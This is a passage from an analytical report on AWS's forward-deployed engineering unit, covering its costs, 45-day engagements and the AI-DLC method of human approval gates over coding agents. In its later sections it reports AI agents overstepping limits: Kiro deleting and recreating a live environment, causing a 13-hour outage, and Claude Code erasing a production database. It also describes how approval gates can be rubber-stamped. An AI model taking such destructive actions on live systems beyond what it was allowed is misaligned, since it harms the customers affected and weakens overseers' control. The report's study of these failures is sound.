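Those later earnings are consumption revenue, the money customers pay AWS for the computing, storage and AI services they use. AWS would charge the customer whenever the refund agent read a complaint, looked up an order or recorded a decision. CIO Dive reported that AWS intends its agents to keep running long after the engineers leave.

Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told investors in July that customers who invest in AI also use more of AWS's ordinary cloud services. He expected the effect to strengthen as more AI systems reach full-scale production, according to VectorShift's transcript of the second-quarter call. Jassy said on the same call that one reason is that when agents use tools, most of the work runs on ordinary processors, not specialised AI chips, and customers also need somewhere to store the data.

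If AWS charges no fee and has to recover the pod's $271,000 entirely from this later use, it needs about $702,000 of spending that the customer would not otherwise have made, at its third-quarter margin of 38.6%. If the refund agent adds $20,000 a month to the shop's bill, AWS breaks even after 35 months. At the margin of a year earlier, about 35%, it would have needed $775,000. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

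| Illustration | Cost left to recover | Added AWS spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, no fee | $271,000 | $702,000 |
| 45 days, $200,000 fee | $71,000 | $184,000 |
| 90 days, no fee | $542,000 | $1.4 million |
| No fee, and the pod completes six engagements a year instead of eight | $367,000 | $949,000 |

A modest up-front fee shortens the payback period more than anything else here. With a $200,000 fee, the shop's $20,000 a month would repay AWS in about nine months. Idle time also matters, because AWS pays its engineers between engagements.

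The average margin is only a rough guide to the profit on one more customer. Serving the shop would not raise overhead such as head office costs, so the extra revenue could be more profitable than average. It could be less profitable if the agent mostly uses another company's AI model and AWS has to share the proceeds. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the agents that help the pod build the system.

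A bigger uncertainty is how much customer spending the unit adds. Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a large AWS partner, told Haranas that by the time a customer brings in AWS's engineers, it has already decided where the system will run and which model it will use. If so, much of the revenue might have reached AWS anyway, only later. Some of the unit's early customers also already used AWS's AI services. On the July call, Jassy named the NBA, the NFL and Southwest Airlines among the users of Amazon's AI work assistant.

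AWS also has trouble supplying the customers it already has. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy expected Amazon to fall short of demand even after raising its capital spending to $220 billion. While the shortage lasts, a new agent that needs scarce AI chips may displace another customer's work and add little to AWS's total revenue. This applies less to storage and databases, and the shortage may end before many of the new agents grow large. Still, the shortage suggests that AWS is spending the money more to keep customers for many years than to increase sales in 2027.

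Amazon's 2027 results almost certainly won't show whether the $1 billion has paid off, though The Next Web expected them to. AWS would need about $2.6 billion of added customer spending to recover the money. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in 2027, from an annual rate of $184 billion, which means over $70 billion of new revenue. Even if all the added spending came in 2027, it would make up less than 4% of that growth, and Amazon's headline results give a single figure for all of AWS.

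Amazon has told investors very little about the unit. Its second-quarter release gave it one item in a list of highlights, naming early customers but not disclosing revenue or the number of engagements. Neither Jassy nor Olsavsky mentioned it in his prepared remarks on the July call. Jassy did say that many deployments had stalled because it was difficult to assemble everything a production agent needs, which is the problem the unit is meant to solve. But he proposed a product instead, a set of ready-made components that customers can use without visiting engineers. Bao's account of the October call is mostly about data centers, chips and AI models.

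### Leaving the engineers and leaving the cloud

The payback calculation works only if customers stay, which is why some observers see the unit as a way to lock them in. Goldstuck (2026), in *Embedded AI engineers are here*, called it "a powerful route to cloud revenue", because a system that AWS engineers build is likely to use AWS's computing, storage, databases and AI services. Finding further work is also part of the engineers' job. The duties in one AWS job advertisement include identifying opportunities to expand AI adoption across the customer's organisation, and those in another, for a less senior post, include doing so within the engagement. Most suppliers do this, but it means the person recommending the next project works for the company that profits from it.

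AWS replies that customers can manage alone. According to Amazon's announcement, they keep the finished system, its documentation and operating instructions, and a knowledge graph (a store of facts about the business that software can query). They also have staff trained to run it all. This is a good answer to the fear of depending on AWS's engineers, but it does little to reduce dependence on AWS's cloud, because everything runs in the customer's own AWS account. The shop would still pay AWS every month while its refund agent ran there, even if it no longer used any AWS engineers.

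AWS customers can choose among AI models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, through a service called Bedrock. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reported Jassy's argument that customers want competing models and the ability to switch between them. A customer could replace an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic without moving its data, and it would pay AWS before and after the change. This keeps customers from depending on one AI developer and gives them another reason to stay with AWS.

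The agent's own code is probably the easiest part to move. Amazon offers an open-source package for building agents, Strands harness, which customers can run with a provider of their choice. The refund agent's permissions, databases and monitoring are harder to move because other clouds handle them differently. Engineers would have to rebuild the connections and test everything again, and a bank or hospital would probably need a new security review. The customer might pay for both systems for a while. It would also have to move the order and payment records or let the agent fetch them from AWS every time.

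Suppose the refund agent costs $240,000 a year to run on AWS and a rival offers to run it for 20% less, which would save the shop $48,000 a year. If three engineers who each cost $400,000 a year need two months to move it, the move costs $200,000 and takes more than four years to pay for itself. The shop would probably stay, even without a contract requiring it to. Forrester expects the cost of leaving to grow as a company's data, workflows and knowledge accumulate around one platform.

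The best argument against this comes from AWS's own promises. If agents can cut months of building to days, they should also make it much cheaper to rebuild a system on another cloud. At a tenth of the cost, the shop's move would pay for itself in five months. Moving the data, reviewing security and retraining staff would still take time, but the code would no longer tie a customer to AWS. A company that already keeps all its records on AWS also gives up less freedom by hiring a pod than one that hasn't yet chosen a cloud.

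### Hiring during job cuts

Taimur Rashid told CRN that the staff AWS is moving into the unit include software engineers who built its production services. Transfers save on recruitment, but each one leaves a product team with one fewer engineer. For outside hires, Exponent lists an expected six or more years of experience. One job advertisement requires American citizenship, a top-secret security clearance and a polygraph test, which suggests that AWS plans to place engineers in intelligence or defense work. Amazon's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager, AWS Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026), an advertisement for a manager of several pods in London, describes the unit as "scaling rapidly" but gives no numbers.

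Bensinger reported that Amazon cut more than 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and the launch of the unit. The cuts affected the whole company, and AWS has not said whether it hired any of the people who lost their jobs into the new unit. The unit could not have absorbed many of them, since even 3,000 posts would equal only a tenth of the cuts. Posts that AWS fills by transfer add no jobs.

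AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, considers junior employees as necessary as ever, *Platformer* reported in *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Amazon's intern hiring doesn't fit very well with The Next Web's contrast between the unit's senior, client-facing jobs and the junior ones that AI is eliminating.

New graduates cannot fill posts that call for six years of experience, so AWS has to compete for engineers many other companies also want. Bensinger cites a LinkedIn report that demand for forward-deployed engineers and similar roles grew 42-fold from 2023 to 2025. If competition pushed the cost of an engineer from $400,000 to $500,000 a year, a 45-day engagement would cost AWS $339,000. If AWS charged no fee, it would need about $877,000 in added customer spending to recover that cost.

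## How a 45-day engagement runs

The cost of an engagement depends mostly on how long it takes. AWS promised deployments in days at the launch, but its method allows 45 days, and by late November it expected 45 to 90. These estimates differ partly because AWS starts counting at different points, and a customer has a lot to settle before any engineers arrive.

### Choosing the customer and the goal

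A customer first contacts its AWS account team, the sales and technical staff who already look after it. Amazon wants customers that have finished experimenting, but has published no test for this and no minimum contract. AWS says in its job advertisements that engineers will join "strategic" enterprise customers, which probably means large companies whose cloud spending could grow. A small company with a good idea may therefore struggle to get a pod.

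Alla Simoneau leads the unit's work on robots and other machines. In an interview on theCUBE, a video channel about business technology, she said that her engineers and the customer's engineers take on a problem "that we've all qualified" and then work together for "call it 45 days" (Stevens, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI*). So AWS and the customer decide whether the problem is suitable before the 45 days begin.

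They also need a goal that a team can test. Brian Mitchell told Constellation Research that AWS starts from the customer's problem and works backwards to the solution. A car insurer that wants help with claims might aim to "settle 40% of small damage claims within a day, with no more wrong payments than now". "Use AI in claims handling" would be too vague, because nobody could say when the pod had finished. To use the 40% goal, the insurer must know how long claims take now and how often its staff pay the wrong amount, and many companies have never measured how often they pay the wrong amount. The two sides must also agree which decisions still need a person's approval.

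### Who takes part

AWS has not published a standard line-up for its pods of five or six people, but its job advertisements describe the roles. An engineer AWS calls an FDE II takes one part of the project, such as the connection to the insurer's payment system, from requirements to daily use, including the monitoring, the tests and the guardrails that limit what an agent can do. A more senior engineer designs the whole system and sets the conditions it must meet before it goes live. Taimur Rashid told CRN that AWS combines software engineers with scientists, so some pods probably include a scientist who works out how to test the agent's decisions.

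The pod's manager may work with it only part-time. AWS says the manager leads 5 to 15 engineers, enough for up to three pods, on one or more engagements at once. Security engineers belong to a separate team and join pods to review the work. According to AWS's job advertisement, the head of that team decides which engagements get security staff first when several need them. A pod could therefore have to wait for AWS's own reviewers as well as the customer's.

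AWS says it embeds its engineers in customer teams, but the job advertisements for both grades of engineer list only 30–50% travel, or 10 to 16 of the about 32 working days in a 45-day engagement. Nabeel Qureshi says Palantir's engineers spent most of the week with the customer. An AWS engineer who lives nearby could do the same without travelling, but pods probably do much of their work remotely.

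Amazon expects the customer's business, engineering and security teams to take part. The insurer would need a claims manager who knows why an experienced handler would refuse a particular claim, engineers who understand its policy records, and a security chief who can approve the launch. Amazon does not say how much of their time an engagement takes. If the insurer assigned four engineers full-time and two other people half-time, it would supply about as many people as AWS. At an assumed $200,000 a year for each full-time post, that would cost about $123,000 over 45 days, on top of AWS's fee.

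### Forty-five minutes, hours and days

AWS calls its method AI 45. Constellation Research reported at the launch that the customer and AWS spend 45 minutes finding an idea, 45 hours building a prototype and 45 days on the engagement. The engagement can be longer or shorter depending on the project.

Marketing Edge, a Nigerian trade publication, described the middle step differently in August. It said the 45 hours are for finding out whether the customer has the data, infrastructure, security controls and economics to make the idea work, and the 45 days start only after that. This version is better for the customer because it can show that the idea won't work before the 45 days begin. A prototype can impress people even if it uses a clean sample of old claims and nobody has settled whether the finance department would let an agent make payments. AWS may well do both, since building a prototype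 with real records is a good way to find gaps in the data.

For the insurer, the first session should produce one type of claim to work on, a person responsible for it and a rough target. After the 45 hours, there should be a prototype that handles a few real claims, even if badly, and a list of obstacles that could stop it from going live. After the 45 days, the agent should be handling new claims every day.

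It is unclear how literally to take the numbers. Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive in residence, told reporters in Johannesburg that AWS always starts with 45 minutes of ideas and then spends 45 days getting into production. He didn't mention the 45 hours, which could mean just under two days of elapsed time, just over a working week for one person, or a single day's work for a pod. The 45 days come to about six and a half weeks if AWS counts weekends and nine weeks if it doesn't.

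Francessca Vasquez called the periods "45-day sprints" when she spoke to CIO Dive. In software development, a sprint is a fixed period of work, after which the team reviews its progress and often starts another. A project could therefore take two sprints and still be on schedule.

### How fast is it really?

Most readers of Amazon's phrase "from months to days" would expect an engagement shorter than 45 days. In its job advertisements, AWS makes the more modest claim that it cuts the time "from months to weeks".

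AWS had also reached the 45-day figure six months before it announced the unit. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the Generative AI Innovation Center, the unit's predecessor, could at first take six to eight weeks to get a project into production, and had since done it in as little as 45 days. Six weeks is 42 days, so the improved figure falls within the original range. The "months" in the launch text may fairly describe how long customers take alone, but AWS was already getting projects into production in weeks.

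The comparison could be unfair to the new unit if its projects are bigger, as Vasquez says. Automating all of claims handling in the time it once took to build a document summariser would be progress. AWS has not published the size or duration of individual projects, so nobody outside the company can check his claim.

By late November, the estimate had widened to 45 to 90 days, the range Julia Chen gave Haranas. AWS gives the same range on its partner blog for projects led by outside firms. Chen applied it to AWS's own engagements too, so partners' inexperience may not fully explain the longer estimate. Simoneau's "call it 45 days" appeared three days after Chen's comments, so AWS staff are still using both figures. The wider range is safer for planning, although AWS has not said how many projects finish within it.

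Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology thought that even 45 to 90 days seemed short, but possible because customers have already chosen a cloud and a model before the engagement starts. His company wants AWS's new partner credential, which brings access to funding and customers, so he has a reason to agree with AWS. But his explanation makes the speed claim less impressive. If an insurer spends six months choosing a cloud and a model and then 45 days building, the whole project takes seven and a half months. AWS can't be blamed for the first six months, but if it leaves them out of its own figure, it should also leave them out of the "months" it compares itself with.

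### An illustrative calendar for an insurer

The following calendar is invented. The car insurer already keeps its records on AWS and has chosen a model. It wants an agent that reads small damage claims, checks them against the policy, asks for missing photographs and proposes a payment.

| Time | Main work | The insurer's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before the start | The insurer contacts its AWS account team | Not yet involved |
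| 6 weeks before | The 45-minute session settles on small damage claims | One attends |
| 5 weeks before | AWS spends 45 working hours on a prototype and checks the data | Answer questions |
| Last 4 weeks before | Lawyers and purchasing staff agree the contract and access to data | Prepare accounts and permissions |
| Days 1–7 | The pod connects to test copies of the insurer's systems and agrees the final target | Watch |
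| Days 8–21 | The pod builds the agent and tests it on 2,000 settled claims | Watch, then build small parts |
| Days 22–31 | The agent proposes decisions on new claims, and staff make every decision | Build with the pod |
| Days 32–38 | Security staff from both companies try to break the system, and the pod repairs it | Build with the pod |
| Days 39–45 | The agent pays claims under $500 in one region | Operate it while the pod watches |

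Even if everything goes to plan, 101 days pass between the insurer's first call and the pod's departure, more than half of them before AWS starts counting the 45 days. At that point, the agent is paying only small claims in one region. AWS could reasonably describe that as being in production, though the insurer's finance director might consider it a good start.

Goldstuck pointed out that AWS's speed depends heavily on the condition of the customer's data and systems. Suppose the insurer's policy system is 20 years old and exports its records only once a night. If a customer cancelled a policy that morning, the agent's records would still list it as active, and the agent could pay a claim it should refuse. Building a live connection would add two weeks.

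Suppose also that a fifth of the 2,000 settled claims have no recorded reason for the decision. The pod can't tell whether the agent is right about these claims, because nobody knows whether the original handler was right. Experienced handlers would need about 67 hours to decide the 400 claims again at ten minutes each, which is most of a week for two people and adds another week to the schedule.

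Security approval can take longer than either. AWS expects such delays. Its advertisement for the head of security says the job includes removing "security blockers" that hold up launches. It also describes a typical day that includes a call with a customer's security chief, who wants proof that the system keeps data properly separated before approving it. If the insurer's security committee meets once a month and asks for changes at its first meeting, the launch could easily slip by three weeks.

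Together, these delays extend the engagement from 45 days to 87, just inside Chen's range. It would take 80 if the handlers worked through the old claims while the engineers built the connection. Counting the eight weeks beforehand, the 87-day version takes 143 days, or nearly five months.

AI agents could probably write much of the code for the connection in a day or two, but they can't make a committee meet sooner or decide who is allowed to see medical details in an injury claim. In comments to Channel Dive, Vasquez advised building in security and governance from the start, which would save more time here than faster programming. If the committee saw the design in the first week, it could request changes while the pod was still building.

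Purchasing is another common delay, though AWS's figures would not include it if the 45 days begin after both sides sign. An insurer that already buys from AWS can often add to an existing contract. A new customer may need to approve AWS as a supplier, agree on who is liable for wrong payments and explain the arrangement to its regulator, which could take longer than the engagement.

### Can the customer run it alone?

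Amazon says the customer's engineers move "from observers to co-builders to autonomous operators". They receive the system, its documentation, the knowledge graph and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for running and repairing the system). Amazon also promises "trained internal champions", meaning employees who can operate the system and teach others, but it doesn't say how many there will be or what standard their training must meet.

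The last stage is the hardest to fit into 45 days, because nobody can practise operating a live system before it is live. The insurer's calendar has one week for it. If serious faults occur at random, on average once every two months, there is an 89% chance that none will occur that week. The insurer's engineers would then face their first serious fault after the pod had gone. They probably also wouldn't have dealt with a hailstorm, which can bring a month's claims in a day.

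A longer handover would help, but AWS has not said how long its engineers stay after a launch. Chen's 45 to 90 days is the time to production, while the 45 days in AI 45 is the length of the engagement. If a system goes live on day 45 and the pod leaves the same day, the customer gets no supervised practice.

The agents AWS leaves behind could make up for some of the missing experience, since they can search the logs and suggest a repair at any hour. But somebody at the insurer still has to judge whether the repair is safe and know what to do when the agents are wrong or unavailable.

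Before the pod leaves, the insurer could test whether its engineers can handle a failure on their own. The AWS engineers would cut the agent's connection to the policy records without warning, in a copy of the system that makes no real payments. The insurer's engineers would have to notice the failure, stop the agent, restore the connection and find the affected claims, using only the runbooks and their own tools. If they needed the pod's help, the handover would not be finished.

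Better evidence would take about six months to collect. By then the insurer would probably have changed a policy rule, lost a trained employee and considered moving to a newer AI model, which can disrupt a system tuned to the old one. AWS could report how many customers had handled such changes without its engineers, how quickly they had fixed faults, and how many had built a second system on their own.

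AWS has published none of these figures. Vasquez judges the unit by how quickly customers build and learn. "The currency that the customers are always talking about right now is speed," she said, according to Quartz (2026). Gaining new abilities is part of becoming independent, but how fast a customer gains them during an engagement doesn't show whether they last. Until AWS publishes a better measure, a cautious customer could make part of the fee depend on passing the rehearsal and hold back another part until its own staff had run the system for three months.

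## How engineers and AI agents divide the work

A pod of five or six people can build a working system in 45 days only if AI agents write most of it. AWS's method for this is the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle (AI-DLC). Agents draft the plans, designs, code and tests in each phase of a project, while people answer the agents' questions and approve or reject the results.

With an ordinary coding assistant, a developer decides what to do next and asks the AI for one piece at a time, such as a function or a test. Alternatively, a developer can describe an application and let the AI build all of it. Raja SP, the AWS architect whose team created AI-DLC, argues in AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle* that both approaches have given disappointing speed and quality, though he offers no figures. Under AI-DLC, the agent proposes the whole sequence of work, but it must ask about anything unclear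 and get approval before carrying out each step.

Product managers, developers and architects do much of the checking together, going through the agent's questions and proposals in a live session, first for the requirements and later for the design and code. AWS calls each cycle of work a bolt, which lasts hours or days and replaces the usual sprint of a few weeks.

### From a request to running software

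The method originally had three phases: Inception, Construction and Operations. AWS has since added two preparatory phases and divided the process into 32 stages. The table condenses the full list in AWS's *The blueprint*.

| Phase | What the agents produce | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization (3 stages) | Folders and records for the project | Nothing, because these stages run automatically |
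| Ideation (7) | A statement of the goal, a feasibility study, the scope, rough screen designs | The scope and the decision to go ahead |
| Inception (8) | Requirements, the system's overall design, a list of separate units to build, a delivery plan | The requirements, the design and the plan |
| Construction (7) | Detailed designs, code, tests and test results | The first bolt, and later ones if the team chooses |
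| Operation (7) | Deployment settings and logs, dashboards, alarms, plans for handling failures | The deployment and the arrangements for running the system |

Few projects need all 32 stages. Fixing a bug in one file takes seven, according to AWS's *The method, the mind, and the machine*. The Japanese technology firm Classmethod tried the software and found that a proof of concept takes eight stages (*Tried running the newly GA'd AI-DLC Workflows v2.5.5 with Kiro CLI*, 2026). Proofs of concept skip the Operation phase, so a pod that starts with one still has to set up monitoring, alarms and plans for failures.

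An AI model that managed its own process could skip a stage or approve its own work. AWS guards against this with ordinary software around the model. A script decides which stage comes next, and the work stops at each approval point, or gate, until a person accepts it or asks for changes. The script rejects an approval if nobody has typed anything since the gate opened. Other scripts add every change to a permanent log, which covered 74 kinds of event by July, according to Classmethod.

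The check for a human presence proves that somebody typed something, but not that they read the work. In AWS's tutorial *Building with AI-DLC using Amazon Q Developer*, four employees use the method to build a river-crossing puzzle. They answer multiple-choice questions about the game, then approve the requirements, the choice of stages, the plan for the code and the code itself by typing "Continue" each time. This is fine for a puzzle, but an engineer who approved a payment system that way would leave much the same record as one who had spent a day checking it.

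In AWS's *Open-Sourcing Adaptive Workflows for AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC)*, the same four employees acknowledge the danger and warn that developers excited by automation often drift into letting the AI decide everything. They recommend group reviews, and tools designed to slow down when agents get ahead of the people checking them.

AWS also lets teams switch off many of the gates. During Construction, people always check the first bolt, a minimal version of the system. The team then chooses, once, whether the agents continue alone or stop for approval at every bolt. In a project with ten bolts, people therefore approve either all ten or only the first before the final round of testing. Agents working alone can't change the project's plan, and the software merges their code only if it passes the automated checks and shows no sign of tampering. Agents also write many of the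 tests used in those checks.

The software changes quickly. Classmethod counted 30 releases in about five weeks. A later release, AWS Labs' *AI-DLC Workflow v2.7.0*, ties each review to the version the reviewer inspected, which should make it easier to notice if an agent changed something afterwards. A customer that takes over a system will have to decide how often to update the tools that built it.

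The AWS tools most closely linked to the method are Kiro, a coding tool whose agents can plan and carry out whole tasks, and Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. AI-DLC also runs in rival tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. AWS's *AI-Driven Development Lifecycle for Financial Services* adds AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates failures, and AWS Security Agent, which looks for weaknesses an attacker could use.

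It is unclear which of these a pod uses, because Amazon's announcement mentions only "agentic deployment technology". The best clue comes from AWS Professional Services, a consulting arm that Francessca Vasquez also leads. In AWS's *Built from the inside out*, she describes its Delivery Agent, in which a supervising agent directs others that specialise in requirements, architecture, code, security, testing and deployment. The agents make low-stakes decisions without human approval.

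### Builders and workers

In descriptions of AWS FDE, the agents that engineers build can be confused with the agents that help them build. Channel Dive reported that AWS pairs each pod with "the agents it builds", while Amazon's announcement describes agents that help with the building. According to CIO Dive, the agents that remain after the engineers leave will both run in the business and help the customer's staff continue the work. The two kinds do different jobs and need different supervision, as the table shows for the car insurer that wants an agent to handle small damage claims.

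| | Agents that help the pod build | Agents that stay in the business |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Write and test the claims software | Handle claims |
| Supervisors | The pod and the insurer's engineers | The insurer's claims staff and the engineers who run the system |
| What they may do alone | Draft designs, code and tests, and build later bolts if a person allows it | Anything within the limits the insurer sets |
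| What needs a person | Moving past a gate, or changing the project's plan | Payments above a limit, and any other exception the insurer chooses |
| What the log should contain | Questions, answers, approvals and changes to the project | Each action and each check of the agent's permissions |

An AWS guide to running agents in manufacturing shows how the second kind can work. In its example, an agent at a car factory tracks parts and orders more when they run low. It can order for only one plant, during set hours, and for less than $50,000 at a time. Software outside the AI model checks every request against these rules before it reaches the purchasing system. An alarm goes off if the agent uses more than 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in five minutes, since it may be stuck in a loop. Staff can then block everything the agent does by changing one rule.

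These limits are much safer than a written instruction to the model because they apply regardless of its output. But someone still has to choose the right rules. A limit of $50,000 per order would not by itself stop the agent from splitting a $90,000 order in two. AWS offers limits on how often an agent can act, which would help if the factory thought to set them.

The guide gives 90% as an example of the correctness an agent might have to reach in testing before launch, and advises companies to set their own threshold according to how much harm a mistake could do. For an agent that pays insurance claims, 90% would be far too low.

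AWS DevOps Agent belongs partly to both groups, because it helps engineers but also works on live systems around the clock. The insurer could keep using it long after the pod left. The insurer would need to decide whether the agent may carry out repairs or only suggest them.

### One feature with two mistakes

Suppose the insurer wants to avoid paying twice for the same damage. During Inception, a coding agent reads the existing claims software and proposes a rule that two claims are duplicates if they have the same policy number and date.

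The claims manager rejects this immediately. One customer has 40 delivery vans on a single policy, and a hailstorm could damage all of them in an afternoon. Under the rule, the insurer would have paid for one van and refused the other 39. The manager adds the registration number and the damaged part to the rule, and the agent revises the requirement. The correction takes five minutes because the requirement is in plain English and the manager reading it knows the business.

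During Construction, agents write a check that searches past payments for the same van, date and part. They also write tests and a simulated payment system to run them on. Every test passes, a reviewing agent finds no problems, and two engineers read the code and approve it.

But the real payment system records each day's payments at midnight, while the simulated one records them immediately. On Tuesday afternoon, a driver and her garage both submit a claim for the same bumper. The check finds no earlier payment for either claim, so the insurer pays twice.

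Reading the code more carefully probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the code meets the requirement. The agents had built a false assumption about the payment system into both the code and the tests. An employee who runs that system might have noticed, but nobody had invited one to the review. The pod could also have found the mistake by sending two matching claims through the real payment system an hour apart. The insurer could use the logs to trace the double payments later, but only once somebody suspected a problem.

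David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review software, described one case in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the live database.

### How much faster, and how good is the code?

No study has yet measured AWS FDE's speed or code quality. The closest large dataset covers more than 50 Amazon teams that used Kiro and other AI tools in their normal work. The 25 teams that also changed how they worked did better than those that only added the tools. AWS's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* reports a median 4.5-fold gain in features deployed per sprint over past performance, and a more than tenfold gain for some teams.

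The pilot was not a controlled trial. If teams chose whether to change their practices, the better-run ones may have been more likely to do so. A team can also deploy more features by making each one smaller. Clare Liguori of AWS discussed the same pilot in a conference talk. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), the written version of the talk, distinguishes deployments from other measures, such as code submissions and revised estimates, and argues that faster coding moves the bottleneck to review and decisions.

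Amazon's most dramatic example is a new engine for running AI models on its Bedrock service, which six engineers built in 76 days. Andy Jassy's shareholder letter, which AWS quotes, compares this with an estimate of 40 engineers for a year. AWS News' *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026) gives 30 developers for 18 months instead. The six engineers spent about 1.25 person-years, a 32-fold reduction in labor by the first estimate and 36-fold by the second. But nobody built the engine without AI agents to test these estimates, and Amazon may have chosen unusually good engineers. The reduction could also have been larger, because software estimates are often too low.

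The customer figures vary just as much. AWS reports that an unnamed European financial institution went from 12 developers delivering 15 features per sprint to three delivering 35, about nine times as many per developer. LexisNexis, which used Kiro and the Delivery Agent, reported 60% faster code delivery. The LexisNexis figure is probably a better guide to what AWS FDE's customers can expect, because it comes from a named customer working with AWS's own consultants. It is also far below the gains inside Amazon, although the measures differ.

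Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. In the best-known one, which the research organisation METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the 19% figure is out of date. When METR tried again with newer tools, it saw signs of a speed-up, but some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which distorted the results. The first trial is still a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions, because the developers misjudged their own speed.

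Most of the evidence on quality comes from companies that sell related products. Nolan reports that CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed code changes in open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI. AI may have worked on different kinds of change, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The security firm Apiiro found that developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues. If that is a simple count, some of the increase could come from developers writing more code.

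In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Senior developers may be better at noticing what needs fixing.

METR also found that human reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. This result matters more for AI-DLC because, when a team lets agents build alone after the first bolt, their code only has to pass automated checks to be merged. If those checks are as lenient as that test, a lot of poor work could reach the final stage before a person sees it. Newer models have probably improved on these results, but AWS has not published a comparable figure for its own method.

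If a team deployed 4.5 times as many features and each had 1.7 times as many issues, its reviewers would have nearly eight times as many issues to find. Combining two unrelated studies is crude, but it explains why AWS wants agents to test and correct their own work before people look at it. AWS also advises banks to require human approval only for "material" changes and to let automated checks handle routine ones. Somebody still has to decide which changes are material, and that can be hard. For example, the insurer's check for duplicates is a small change that is easy to reverse, but it controls who gets paid.

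### The Kiro outage

Amazon has already had one disruption that involved an AI agent with too little supervision, though it disputes that AI was the cause. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing AWS system the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. In both cases, the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers, and nobody else had to approve the changes, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

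A spokesperson confirmed the December outage to Reuters but said it affected only a feature for managing costs. In its published reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a badly configured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. AWS told The Decoder that Kiro asks for permission before acting unless users change its settings.

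The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Kiro could delete the environment because of the access role, and the missing second approval helps explain why nobody stopped it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second reviewer is a normal protection against human mistakes too, so the new rule doesn't contradict the claim of user error, although The Decoder saw a tension between them.

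The second incident is harder to judge. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open whether it affected something internal.

AI-DLC's gates might not have prevented the December outage, because they only control when a project moves to its next stage. What an agent can change in the meantime depends on the access role. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, making this distinction at the company's re:Invent conference: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." AWS launched Greenlight, a product for keeping agents within set limits, at the conference. A careful pod would give its coding agents access only to copies of the insurer's systems and require a second person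 to approve any change to the live ones.

In March, outages also hit Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing its code. This is one anonymous opinion, but AWS's own staff warned about the same drift.

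The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident outside Amazon. He was updating a website with Claude Code, and a set-up mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as safe to delete. It erased a database containing years of course material, which Grigorev recovered with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish. As in the December outage, the agent had access to a live system and no second person checked the deletion first.

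### What one project can teach the next

Amazon promises that "each customer project compounds intelligence for their next", which probably means that a customer's second project benefits from its first. AI-DLC can do this by saving a person's corrections to an agent as written rules for the project, the team or the whole organisation. Agents read these rules before later work, but the AI model itself stays the same.

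After the mistake about the vans, the insurer could record that one policy may cover many vehicles. Its next project would start with that rule, tested connections to the claims system, and a set of old claims to test on. Errors can also accumulate this way. If somebody wrongly recorded that the payment system updates immediately, every later project would start with that error.

AWS also wants to reuse work across customers. In one job advertisement, it asks engineers to create reusable platforms and feed what they learn back into AWS services. In another, it asks managers to use patterns they see across customers to influence AWS's product plans. Vasquez writes that Professional Services puts lessons from past engagements into files that its agents consult. In *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, Pinapala makes a similar promise about the tools partner firms carry between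 projects.

Some of this poses little risk to confidentiality. A connection to widely used payment software, or a test that submits two matching claims an hour apart, would be useful to any insurer and reveal almost nothing about the one it was first built for. The insurer's records and its exact rules for spotting fraud are confidential, since a rival could copy the rules and a fraudster could use them to avoid detection.

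The difficult cases are in between. Suppose the insurer has learned over ten years that a garage's history predicts fraud better than the driver's does. AWS could share this finding without moving any customer data, but the insurer might consider it one of its most valuable secrets. Removing the insurer's name would offer little protection if AWS had worked with only two insurers in the country. Amazon says customer data "never leaves the customer's governance framework", but doesn't explain in its announcement whether this covers lessons as well as records.

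AWS can therefore reuse general technical work across customers without breaching confidentiality, but it should need a customer's permission to reuse knowledge of how that customer's business operates. The insurer could also ask to approve a list of everything the pod wants to take away at the end of the engagement. That would cover files but not what the engineers remember. Consulting firms often keep staff who have worked for one client away from its direct rivals for a time. AWS could do the same, but the next insurer would then get a pod that knows less about insurance.

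## The company knowledge graph that the teams leave behind

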